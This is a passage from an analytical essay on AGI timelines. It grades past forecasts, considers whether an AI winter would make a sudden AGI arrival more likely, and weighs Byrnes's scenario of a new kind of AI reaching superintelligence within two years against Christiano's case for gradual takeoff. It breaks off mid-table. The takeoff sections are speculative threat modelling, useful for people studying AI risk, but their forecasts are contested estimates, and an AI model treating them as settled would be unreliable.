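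Todd writes that "almost everyone" expected slower progress than occurred, but one group of enthusiasts mostly didn't. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who had answered a survey about the coming year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of machine-learning research, where 1 is the level of a human expert, they forecast 1.1 and AI scored 1.13. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on cybersecurity and 13 points too low on simple computer use, but 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

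The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. They underestimated revenue by half, and they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. On this evidence, people who follow AI closely can predict test scores a year ahead fairly well, but they are worse at predicting how the world will react.

### Grading AI 2027 and the company leaders

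*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it described its future month by month. For each measurable prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. Annual revenue at the leading company was slightly ahead ($20 billion against a predicted $18 billion), while company valuations were months behind. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. AI's speed-up of AI research was far behind the scenario, mainly because the authors decided they had overestimated it from the start.

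The overall grade of 65% depends on how they combined the results. They averaged within categories first so that the seven predictions about computing power wouldn't outweigh the other eight. Averaging all 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

Turning the pace into a date takes one division:

months needed = months in the scenario ÷ pace

The scenario's takeoff begins about 21 months after its publication in April 2025. If events continue at 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would begin 32 months after publication, in December 2027. At 75%, it would begin after 28 months, in August 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power to slow, which moved the December 2027 date to mid-2028.

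Their August grade of 70–90% suggests that events had started to catch up with the scenario, though some of the improvement may come from a change in what they graded. Lifland and colleagues dropped the predictions about test scores in mid-2025 before grading again, and the programming score had been one of the clear misses. They also list new failures: the Chinese government hadn't merged the country's AI projects, and public attention to AI hadn't grown at all on the survey they had picked to measure it. They call the prediction about public attention their biggest error.

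All of these assessments are the authors' own, though they publish the details. *AI 2027* described roughly the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, they expected an AI coder better than any human about a year and a half later than in the scenario. Progress could therefore be slower than in the scenario and still match their forecasts.

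A reader on the EA Forum has graded another forecast of fast progress, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three major predictions as on track, four as undecided or too early to grade, and one, that openly available models would fade away, as clearly wrong.

Company leaders are the main group Todd found too optimistic, though only slightly. His rule is that what they say will happen in six months takes six to 18 months. In January 2026, Amodei forecast that AI would handle most software engineering within six to 12 months. Under Todd's rule, that would happen between July 2026 and January 2029. The range is wide but still useful, because it rules out the common assumption that such claims are just salesmanship.

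The leaders' statements about AGI are harder to score. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in January 2025 that "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", a claim that no event could refute in the short run. 80,000 Hours interprets the leaders' statements from that month as a 25% chance of AGI by 2026. If 2026 ends without AGI, that will be only weak evidence against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 75% chance.

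### The swing of 2025 and 2026

Opinion has changed direction three times in two years. Around the start of 2025, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, convinced many people that AGI was close. Hassabis said it was three to five years away. By the end of the year opinion had reversed, for the technical reasons that people with long timelines still give. Metaculus's median on the stricter question had moved from July 2031 to November 2033, and Hassabis was saying AGI was five to ten years away.

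In January 2026 the presenter of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded an episode explaining the pessimism about AI progress. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if anyone fully automated AI research in 2027. Within weeks he had to add an update. Over the winter holidays, programmers and complete amateurs had tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A Google engineer reported that it had built a prototype in an hour of a system her team had spent a year exploring. On the same day in early February, Anthropic and OpenAI released much better models and said the models had helped to build themselves.

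The update warned that the excitement was partly self-reinforcing, and that opinion had probably overshot in late 2025 and again since. So far the second swing has continued rather than reversed. By July the Metaculus forecast had moved back to October 2032, Hassabis has now shortened his estimate to two or three years, and in November the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027.

Measured progress varied much less than opinion did. Epoch AI's index had been rising at about the same fast rate since the spring of 2024, and the models that disappointed people in 2025 fit that trend. Kokotajlo has suggested that forecasts jump after a striking release because it prompts people to rethink their timelines, and they then account for years of neglected evidence all at once. If he's right, the jump is partly a late response to older evidence and partly a matter of mood, so its size is a poor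 measure of what the release itself proved.

Metaculus's swing was quite small. The dates it gave in January 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 average about September 2032, and all three are within about 14 months of that average.

### How far to move a forecast

Researchers' forecasts moved from 2060 to 2047 to 2042, but this trend doesn't by itself show that they should now say 2035. A forecaster who can already tell which way next year's evidence will push her forecast should change it now. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that people were slow to learn, but not that they still are, and Metaculus's forecast has twice moved later.

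The bigger difficulty is using test scores to judge when AGI will arrive. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher test scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. So a year of results on five tests gave no reason to prefer either group's view of AGI. People can also agree about the tests and disagree about AGI. Ege Erdil gives late dates for AGI largely because he thinks high scores mean less than others suppose, so no FrontierMath score could prove him wrong.

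Economic forecasts point the same way. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on growth or employment by now, and he says it hasn't had one. That was an easier forecast, since predicting no great change over 18 months is nearly always safe, but it means that the people who underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics didn't expect too little of it in every area.

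When AI passes tests earlier than a forecaster expected, how much her AGI date changes depends heavily on whether she also expects the remaining progress to be faster. For example, a hypothetical forecaster in the summer of 2025 expects AI to master the hardest tests in five years, by 2030, and to need another 12 years to do everything else people do, which puts AGI in 2042. AI then masters the tests in about one year. If this doesn't change her estimate for the remaining work, her AGI date moves four years earlier, to 2038. If she decides that the remaining work will also go five times as fast, she expects it to take about two and a half years, which puts AGI around the end of 2028.

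The failures with real shops and cafés are a good reason to stay near the first answer, but the early revenue is some reason to choose a slightly earlier date. If she assumes that the rest goes a fifth faster, 12 years become ten and her date becomes 2036. As a rough judgement, a slow forecast from before 2026 should come forward by four to six years. One from the spring of 2026, such as the expert panel's, should come forward by perhaps two or three, because the panellists had already seen part of the surprise. A median in the 2050s stays well beyond 2040 after either correction.

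Forecasts of fast progress need a smaller correction in the other direction, toward later dates. If progress runs at three quarters of the expected pace, two years become two years and eight months. Company leaders' timelines may need to be stretched by up to three times, which would put Hassabis's two to three years anywhere from 2028 to 2035. However, Todd's rule is based on claims about the next few months, and nobody has tested it over years.

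Alexander warns against lightly correcting forecasts for bias. People who expect AGI late point out that forecasters fall for hype, while people who expect it soon point out that they cling to the status quo. Both groups forget that forecasters have usually thought about these biases and tried to allow for them. In 2023 he settled for a range of 10 to 40 years, or roughly 2033 to 2063. His median is now 2034, near the early end of that range.

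## Does the end of an AI winter make a sudden arrival more likely?

A sudden arrival of AGI is probably more likely after an AI winter than after steady progress, but the winter itself would do little to cause it. Forecasters have lagged behind progress even with AI in the news every day. After ten years of low funding and low expectations, they would probably lag further, and AGI might then catch everyone unprepared. But eight years of falling chip prices would give researchers only about as much extra computing power as two years of growth at the present pace.

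### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. During a winter, computers keep getting cheaper because other industries go on buying chips, and the researchers who stay in the field keep learning.
2. Investors, officials and journalists lose interest in AI and expect little from it.
3. Somebody finds the missing idea, which can run at once on the computers that have become available in the meantime.
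4. The first successes bring the money back quickly.
5. AI then improves faster than people expect, and faster than anyone has prepared for.

No well-known author seems to have made this whole argument. Its parts come from different people, and it could refer to either of two AI winters. If it refers to the slump after the expert-systems boom, the claim is that the winter is over and a jump could come at any time. If it refers to a future winter, the claim is that today's boom will collapse, AGI will drop out of the news, and a breakthrough will come in the late 2030s, when nobody is ready for it.

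The third step has the most theory behind it. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a popular argument that human-level AI would arrive before 2060 because cheap computers would soon match the human brain and software would follow within two decades. ("Singularity" is an older word for runaway growth in machine intelligence.) They asked what would happen if software turned out to be the hard part.

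Sandberg explained their reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post he wrote the day after they presented the paper. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about the biggest computer its makers can afford. They will have no spare machines for more copies, so further progress will depend on how fast they can get chips. But if the bottleneck is an idea, computers will keep improving after they are powerful enough to run a human-level AI. When somebody has the idea, there will be enough hardware to run many copies immediately. If the price of computing halves every 1.7 years and the idea comes 17 years after one copy would have been affordable, the same budget would run 1,024 copies.

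Sandberg concluded that an early arrival would probably be gradual and a late one sudden, and that it was hard to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and gradual. He also thought most societies would be unprepared for a breakthrough "after endless disappointing performance over a long time." This is nearly the same as the winter argument, except that his overhang grows the longer the idea takes to find, regardless of how much funding researchers have.

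His evidence that software was the bottleneck looks much weaker now. He wrote that hardware had become a billion times more powerful since 1970 and that the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Two years later, neural networks began to get better results from more hardware.

### What happened in 2012

The recovery of 2012 is the best available test of the argument. It began with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li spent more than two years building. At the time, most researchers worked with tiny amounts of data and doubted that more would help. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the project strained Li's research budget, and few people paid attention to ImageNet in the first couple of years after its 2009 release.

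From 2010, teams competed every year to write programs that could label the photographs. In 2010 and 2011, every team got at least 25% of them wrong. In 2012, a University of Toronto team's neural network, AlexNet, got only 16.4% wrong, while every other team still got at least 25% wrong.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates how far AlexNet departed from the trend. It was three years ahead of earlier progress by raw error rate, four years ahead on a logarithmic scale, and six years ahead by 1 divided by the error rate. The last two measures account for errors getting harder to remove as fewer remain. All three estimates depend on just two earlier contests, too few to establish much of a trend. Even the largest estimate is well short of the ten-year jump AI Impacts was testing for.

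The Toronto team trained AlexNet in five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. Gamers had in effect paid for the hardware while AI was out of fashion, which fits the first step of the argument. The third step fits less well, because neural networks were decades old and already in commercial use before the hardware and data they needed to improve became available. Even in 2012, the cards' memory and the training time the team would tolerate limited the size of the network, and the team expected faster cards and more data to improve it. In Sandberg's terms, hardware was the bottleneck, so progress should have been gradual.

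Progress was gradual, in that ten years passed before ChatGPT. A shortage of money can't explain the whole delay, because a large company could have bought thousands of such graphics cards in 2012. But nobody yet knew how to turn that much computing power into a useful language model. The transformer didn't arrive until 2017, and developers then had to learn how to train large ones.

A more sudden release of built-up resources came after ChatGPT. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) lists what was already available in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could easily switch to making AI chips. Vast amounts of text were already digital. Most office work had already moved onto computers, where AI could be applied to it. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of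 2022.

Figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) suggest that the surge was brief. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. The sixfold growth gives the fourth step of the argument some support, because it shows that investment and production can grow that fast after a striking success. But the surge came ten years after AlexNet, in the middle of a boom, and it didn't produce AGI. The resources that built up before and during the last winter have already gone into the present boom, and customers now want more computing power than the industry can supply. The end of that winter therefore gives little reason to expect a jump now.

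### What eight years of cheaper chips are worth

A future winter could build up a new stock of unused computing power. The size of that stock depends mainly on how fast chips get cheaper. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. Its older work on graphics chips found longer doubling times of 2.07 years for the chips typically used in machine-learning research and 2.95 years for the fastest chips at any given time.

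Two formulas convert these rates into something comparable with today's growth:

gain from cheaper chips = 2^(length of winter ÷ doubling time)

equivalent years of boom = log(gain) ÷ log(5)

The 5 is there because the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. For a winter of eight years:

| Performance per dollar doubles every | The same budget buys | Equivalent years of boom |
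|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years (AI chips, 2023–2025) | 26 times as much | 2.0 |
| 2.07 years (older figure, machine-learning chips) | 15 times as much | 1.7 |
| 2.5 years (older figure, graphics chips of all kinds) | 9 times as much | 1.4 |
| 2.95 years (older figure, fastest chips) | 7 times as much | 1.2 |

The lower rows may be the better guide to a winter, because the 1.7-year figure comes from three years of booming demand. Nearly all the gain in those years came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Before that, performance per dollar had been improving by only about 6% a year. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years, which would put the eight-year gain between 11-fold and 52-fold. Even a 52-fold gain is only as much growth as two and a half years of boom would bring.

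The gain is so small because most of the recent growth in training compute has come from spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance each dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold, so compute has grown roughly 5-fold a year. A winter would stop the rise in spending and leave only the factor of 1.5. Compute would then take four years to grow as much as it does in one year of the boom. Even a milder boom would add far more compute than a winter, since growth of 2.5-fold a year for eight years comes to about 1,500-fold.

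Progress could look more sudden than this to people who remember only the winter. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion before the winter and $10 million in its last year, and a breakthrough then brings spending back to $1 billion within twelve months. If a dollar now buys 26 times as much computing power as it did before the winter, the new run uses 26 times as much as the old record. But it uses about 100 times as much as the previous year's run, an increase that would have taken nearly three years during the boom. The money might not buy computing power that quickly, though, because a very large data centre takes about two years to build. The developer would need to find existing data centres with spare capacity.

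A winter, especially a short one, might leave such data centres behind. Second Thoughts reports that experts used to estimate the useful life of AI chips at three to five years, but four-year-old chips now rent for more than they did recently. A three-year winter would therefore leave most of today's chips working and cheap to rent. An eight-year winter would outlast many of them, and researchers would depend on whatever had replaced them.

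The jump could be much bigger if the new method needed far less computing power, as Steven Byrnes expects. A method that is 1,000 times as efficient would immediately provide as much gain as 4.3 years of boom. After an eight-year winter, the combined gain would be 26,000-fold, or 6.3 years of boom. But about two thirds of those years would come from the method, which would be just as efficient if somebody discovered it during a boom, when there would be more chips to run it on.

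### What a winter would take away

The first step of the argument assumes that other industries keep improving chips while AI is out of favour. In the 1990s and 2000s, AI was a small customer, so its troubles hardly affected chip makers. AI is now one of their largest customers. Second Thoughts cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's output of DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. If those orders disappeared, chip makers could go back to making chips for phones and games, and later switch to AI again. But they would have far less reason to expand their factories or pay for the next generation of AI chips.

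A winter would also drive researchers away. This matters less if Sandberg is right that discoveries have to come one after another, because each experiment depends on the last. He thought 10,000 people working for a year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten. If so, a field that lost 90% of its researchers could still make most of the important discoveries. It would be less able to use them, because large-scale training requires many engineers, and by then most would have found other jobs.

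Scott Alexander objects that there might be no winter at all. He expects the search for a new method to take only a few months, after which, he wrote in Astral Codex Ten, "scaling will continue from wherever it left off", at about the same rate. He says new paradigms have let progress continue in the past when extra computing power stopped improving the old method's results. On this view, progress would flatten briefly and then resume without a leap.

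The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 partly supports him. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Alexander's rule wouldn't predict this faster progress, but the scores didn't jump suddenly. Reasoning was also an addition to language models, so its effect can't tell us what would happen if something replaced them.

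Alexander's account depends on the search being short. Investors could easily tolerate a few months of confusion, which is much less time than it takes to build a large data centre. If the search took five years, many would leave, and the winter argument would apply again.

### A stall as a warning sign

Even if an AI winter doesn't cause a sudden arrival, one may be more likely afterward. When AI stops improving despite plenty of money and chips, the most likely reason is that researchers are missing an idea, and a single discovery could then change a great deal at once.

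An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures, and present methods are enough for AGI in half of them. In that half, progress stalls in 10% of futures, and AGI arrives suddenly in 10%. In the other half, an idea is missing. Progress stalls in 60% of those futures, and AGI arrives suddenly in 40%. Within each half, a stall doesn't change the chance that AGI arrives suddenly.

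| | Futures with a stall | Futures without a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods are enough | 50, of which 5 sudden | 450, of which 45 sudden |
| An idea is missing | 300, of which 120 sudden | 200, of which 80 sudden |
| Total | 350, of which 125 sudden (36%) | 650, of which 125 sudden (19%) |

A sudden arrival is nearly twice as likely after a stall as without one, but the stall never causes it. A government therefore wouldn't make a sudden arrival any less likely by keeping AI research well funded throughout the stall. An official who sees progress stall should still raise her estimate of the chance of a sudden arrival from 25%, the average over all 1,000 futures, to 36%.

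How much she should raise it depends on why progress stopped. A banking crisis or a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could cut off money or hardware while models were still improving, and a stall of that kind would not be evidence that ideas are missing. A stall in which companies spend more every year but their models don't improve would be much stronger evidence.

AI winters probably do have some effect of their own through the second step of the argument, loss of attention, because the same technical jump is more dangerous if nobody is watching for it.

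### How likely another winter is

AI has had one or two winters in about 70 years, depending on whether Haigh is right about the 1970s. If winters begin at random, the chance that one starts within the next six years is 8% based on one past winter and 16% based on two. These figures are only a starting point because the history is so short.

The main reason to go higher is how much money is at stake. Epoch AI estimates capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, well above Wiblin's estimate of $600 billion for 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course for about $200 billion in revenue. By Wiblin's rule, new data centres have to bring in about as much each year as they cost to build, so spending $1 trillion a year makes sense only if AI revenue also rises by about $1 trillion a year. Some of the return appears in other revenue, and at Meta, AI has apparently paid for itself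 by improving advert targeting, but the gap is still very large.

Investment could also collapse while AI revenue was still growing. Suppose revenue has been rising by $400 billion a year, which by the same rule justifies $400 billion of new data centres. If it then rises by only $200 billion a year, investment halves, even though customers are paying more than ever. Chip makers would suffer badly, but researchers would still have the existing data centres and a growing income, so this would be a mild winter or none at all.

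The strongest reason for a lower estimate is that customers, unlike the disappointed buyers of expert systems in the 1980s, want more AI than they can get. In 2026, AI companies, especially Anthropic, have been tightening usage limits or charging by use instead of a flat fee because they don't have enough chips. Second Thoughts considers revenue growth unlikely to slow enough to end the boom, and expects AI to keep improving unless there is a serious recession, and perhaps even then.

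A plateau is much more likely than a winter. According to Epoch AI, the top companies don't use a large part of the world's AI computing power, which is one reason their computing power has been able to grow faster than the total. Once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips, and speeding up production would take dramatic economic changes when spending is already near $1 trillion a year. Together with the other limits on inputs expected near 2030, this makes a slowdown probable if AGI hasn't arrived by then. But if spending leveled off at $1 trillion a year, companies would still buy an enormous number of chips every year and have strong reasons to look for a better method. Most of the chips would be in use, but companies could move them from existing products to a new method within weeks. That overhang would be larger than the one a winter would leave.

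A fair guess is that there is a 10 to 20% chance of an AI winter starting by 2032, with investment down by half or more for several years. Even if half of such winters ended in a sudden arrival, which is a high estimate, this would add only 5 to 10 percentage points to the overall chance that AGI arrives suddenly.

### Who would still be listening

A slump would hurt the reputations of people who had warned about AI, including some who had made no mistake. Benjamin Todd has pointed out that after a crash they might look like alarmists who had fallen for another bubble, and that new laws would be harder to pass for some years. Many donors to AI safety work also hold much of their wealth in AI companies, so their wealth would shrink at the same time as the public stopped listening to the warnings.

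The more confident a forecaster was that AGI would arrive by a certain date, the more trust she deserves to lose if it doesn't. Suppose a listener trusts two forecasters equally, and the first gives AGI a 50% chance by 2032 while the second gives it 10%. If 2032 passes without AGI, the first had given that outcome a 50% chance and the second 90%. The listener should now think it 36% likely that the first is the better forecaster (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9)), down from 50%. If the first had instead given AGI a 90% chance, the figure would fall to 10%. A forecaster who said 50% therefore deserves to lose only a modest amount of trust, but the public may not distinguish her from someone who promised AGI by that date.

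Her forecast for the following years could be more worrying than before. Suppose she had given AGI a 50% chance by 2032, a 25% chance between 2033 and 2040, and a 25% chance later or never. If 2032 passes without AGI, the first 50% is ruled out and the other two figures double, so she now gives AGI a 50% chance by 2040. She should lower this somewhat if the slump suggests that an important idea is missing. But her audience may stop listening just when she considers the next eight years about twice as risky as she did before.

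Expectations fell in 2025, a disappointing year but not an AI winter. Funding kept growing, to a record level, and AI was "gradually but relentlessly" becoming more useful, as 80,000 Hours put it. Several years of real decline would probably lower expectations more.

During the last AI winter, some progress became harder to see because researchers avoided the term "AI". In another slump, news coverage and conference attendance would be poor guides to progress, so anyone following AI would have to keep testing what the systems could do.

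A slump might not give society much useful extra time either. OpenAI and DeepMind set out to build AGI long before there was much money in it, and would probably keep trying on smaller budgets. Safety research and regulation depend more on public concern, so they could weaken while work on AGI continued. In 2010, Sandberg thought institutions should be ready for a late, unexpected breakthrough, but doubted that anyone would maintain them for years to guard against something that seemed unlikely.

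## Could a new kind of AI go from obscure to superhuman within two years?

A new kind of AI could go from obscure to superhuman within two years, but the chance is probably only about one in ten. This could happen without an AI winter first. The case depends mainly on the claims that the first working version would be cheap to train and would need very little further research, and nobody can check either claim yet.

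### From the brain to superintelligence

Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that this could happen. ("Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise to superintelligence.) The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks it runs more or less a single general learning method. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly compact method for learning almost anything must exist. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but they have built only toy simulations from them.

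He thinks language models lack this method and will never reach AGI. His test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He thinks developers are making up for the missing method with huge amounts of computing power and labour. He doesn't argue for this premise in the essay, and expects events to settle it quite soon.

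Byrnes expects the new method to need far less computing power than today's language models. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. He puts the training compute at about a thousandth of what leading language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100 chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. Each chip can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, so ten would need at least 23 days, which is close to his estimate.

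Byrnes also estimates that once the new method did anything that looked impressive and relevant to AGI, it would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario.

He thinks researchers might work on the method for decades while it is good only for small demonstrations. He expects the new paradigm to arrive "probably 5 to 25 years" after 2025, so he predicts a very sudden takeoff on a fairly long timeline.

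The new AI would then go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent in zero to two years, where zero means that a single training run passes both points. Hardly anyone would have used it by then, because it would be less useful than language models until shortly before it became superintelligent. Its developers also wouldn't need revenue to pay for chips, and an engineer would achieve more by improving the model than by turning it into a product.

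### Copying people or learning from scratch

Byrnes expects such a short last stretch mainly because of how the new AI would learn. A language model learns mostly by imitating human writing. It picks up a great deal of human ability quickly, but it isn't clear how to take it far beyond what people already know. People learn differently. In Byrnes's example, a person who hears something she doesn't understand says "huh?" instead of repeating it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but a language model trained on data without one wouldn't.

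Byrnes's analogy is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves with no human games to copy. Reaching the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but becoming far better than any human took very little more. A general AI that learned from scratch would have to master language and do useful intellectual work before anyone thought it relevant to AGI. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would let an AI get that far but keep it from reaching superintelligence. Developers could then make the AI bigger and faster, and run many copies that share what they learn.

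None of this depends on AI speeding up its own development. An AI that could take over AI research would already have the general ability in question, so its help would only shorten a period that was short anyway.

### Why a worse version usually comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the opposing case in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would also change the world, and many people would be competing to make one. He therefore expects AI that can make the world economy grow by 50% a year to come before AI that can make it grow by 100%, probably by some years.

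He turned this into a test. Takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes growth of 19% a year. Two invented histories show the difference:

| | Growth in five successive years | Growth over the first four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
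| Visible early | 15%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 100% | output multiplies by 2.7 | gradual |
| No warning | 3%, 3%, 3%, 5%, 100% | output multiplies by 1.15 | sudden |

Christiano's gradual takeoff is still extremely fast by ordinary standards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts quotes, calls a takeoff slow only if it takes decades or centuries, and moderate if it takes months or years. By those definitions, Christiano's gradual takeoff and most of Byrnes's range are moderate. Even on a smooth trend, without any jump, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives a 15% chance that AI will take less than a year to go from being able to do 20% of economic tasks to being able to do all of them.

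The test is more useful for settling the argument afterwards than as a warning, because output can lag well behind what AI can do. In Byrnes's scenario, superintelligence would exist before the new method had affected output at all.

Christiano thinks the best argument against a gradual takeoff is the gap between chimpanzees and people, which evolution crossed quickly and with enormous effects. He replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will be trying to make every version of an AI useful, so an AI slightly below human level should be much more useful than a chimpanzee. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

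### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, examines whether other technologies improved suddenly. It covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridges, explosives and chess programs. The researchers measured each jump by the number of years by which it beat the earlier trend:

size of jump in years = (improvement ÷ earlier improvement per year) − years since the last data point

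In their example, a measure had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago. It is now 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, but many were in trends too irregular to show what normal progress would have been. Only 14 were both larger than a century and clearly outside the earlier trend. Ten events caused those 14, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

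| Event | What improved | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 years |
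| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of bridge spans | over 100 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 years |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 years |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

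These cases overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers had no formal procedure for choosing them and deliberately looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped (AI Impacts, 2019). Even so, a clear jump of over a century occurred only about once per thousand years in the average trend. At that rate, the chance of one in a given trend over the next 25 years is about 2.5%. Most of the jumps came after 1800, so the modern rate may be higher. But neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years.

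Byrnes's scenario doesn't require a jump of a century. If steady progress would have reached superintelligence in 20 years and a new method gets there in two, the jump is 18 years. But the study found six clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years, and including them would raise the 2.5% only to about 3.5%.

The way some of these jumps happened also supports his view. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes couldn't fly that far until 1919, and by then they were around four times as fast, so the transatlantic record reflected sixteen years of steady improvement all at once. A new kind of AI might also improve for years without setting any records, then suddenly overtake language models. But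 anyone following aeroplanes in 1918 could have seen the jump coming, and Grace thinks people could have predicted the missile jump in the same way. Measuring how fast obscure methods are improving, as well as how good the best AI is, would therefore help give warning of a new paradigm.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable fits both sides of the argument. As Christiano would expect, a poor version came first. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable worked for only about a month. But it was still an enormous jump in how fast a short message could cross the Atlantic.

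Grace counts 4.6 jumps of more than ten years' progress per trend for single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for other measures. Superintelligence would require improvement in almost every cognitive field, not just in one feature, so the record favours Christiano's view.

### Would somebody have found it already?

If a much better method existed, one might expect an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year to have found it. Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat, but these are poor comparisons for AI because nobody had spent billions looking for them.

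Byrnes's comparison with the Riemann hypothesis is better. Mathematicians have tried to prove it for generations, with a $1 million prize on offer, but the proof might still turn out to be short. A long search that fails is some evidence that an idea is hard to find, but it doesn't show that the idea is complicated. Byrnes also has a working example in the brain, which most people who imagine new technologies lack.

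Even if intelligence is simple, that isn't enough reason to expect a sudden jump in AI progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. To expect one from AI, we'd need reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions, and evidence that such inventions tend to cause jumps.

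Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, and Christiano calls them the biggest exception to his rule. They depended on newly discovered physics, and by the time anyone understood they were possible, they were already worth building on a huge scale. Byrnes suggests that a similar gap in understanding may be holding up AI now. However, the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money and took far more than 30 person-years to turn the sudden discovery into a bomb.

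### Naming the bottleneck

Byrnes thinks anyone who expects gradual progress should be able to name the obstacle that would slow it down. That obstacle would have to let the new AI do impressive things but keep it from reaching superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. If developers got stuck, they could look for tricks in about 100,000 neuroscience papers on how the brain works.

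A commenter under the essay names efficiency as one. The first working version might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain uses in learning, and closing that gap would take time. Modern language models also have a simple core, which the commenter thinks would fit in a 30-page guide, but they took many years to develop. In a note from July 2026, Byrnes replies that language models went through a long series of improvements because they depend on data and computing power, which wouldn't apply to a brain-like AI.

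The commenter also disputes the AlphaZero analogy and measures ability in standard deviations, a unit of how widely people differ. A skilled Go player is about 2 above the median, and a strongly superhuman program would be about 7.5 above it, a gap of 5.5. So:

extra compute needed = 10^(5.5 ÷ gain from each tenfold increase in compute)

The commenter estimates that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations with each tenfold increase in compute, but expects a gain of about 1.2 for AI near the level of the best humans. The last two columns below start from Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10^22 FLOP and from 1,000 times that, about what GPT-4 used.

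| Gain per tenfold increase | Extra compute needed | Total from Byrnes's start | Total from a GPT-4-sized start |
|---|---|---|---|
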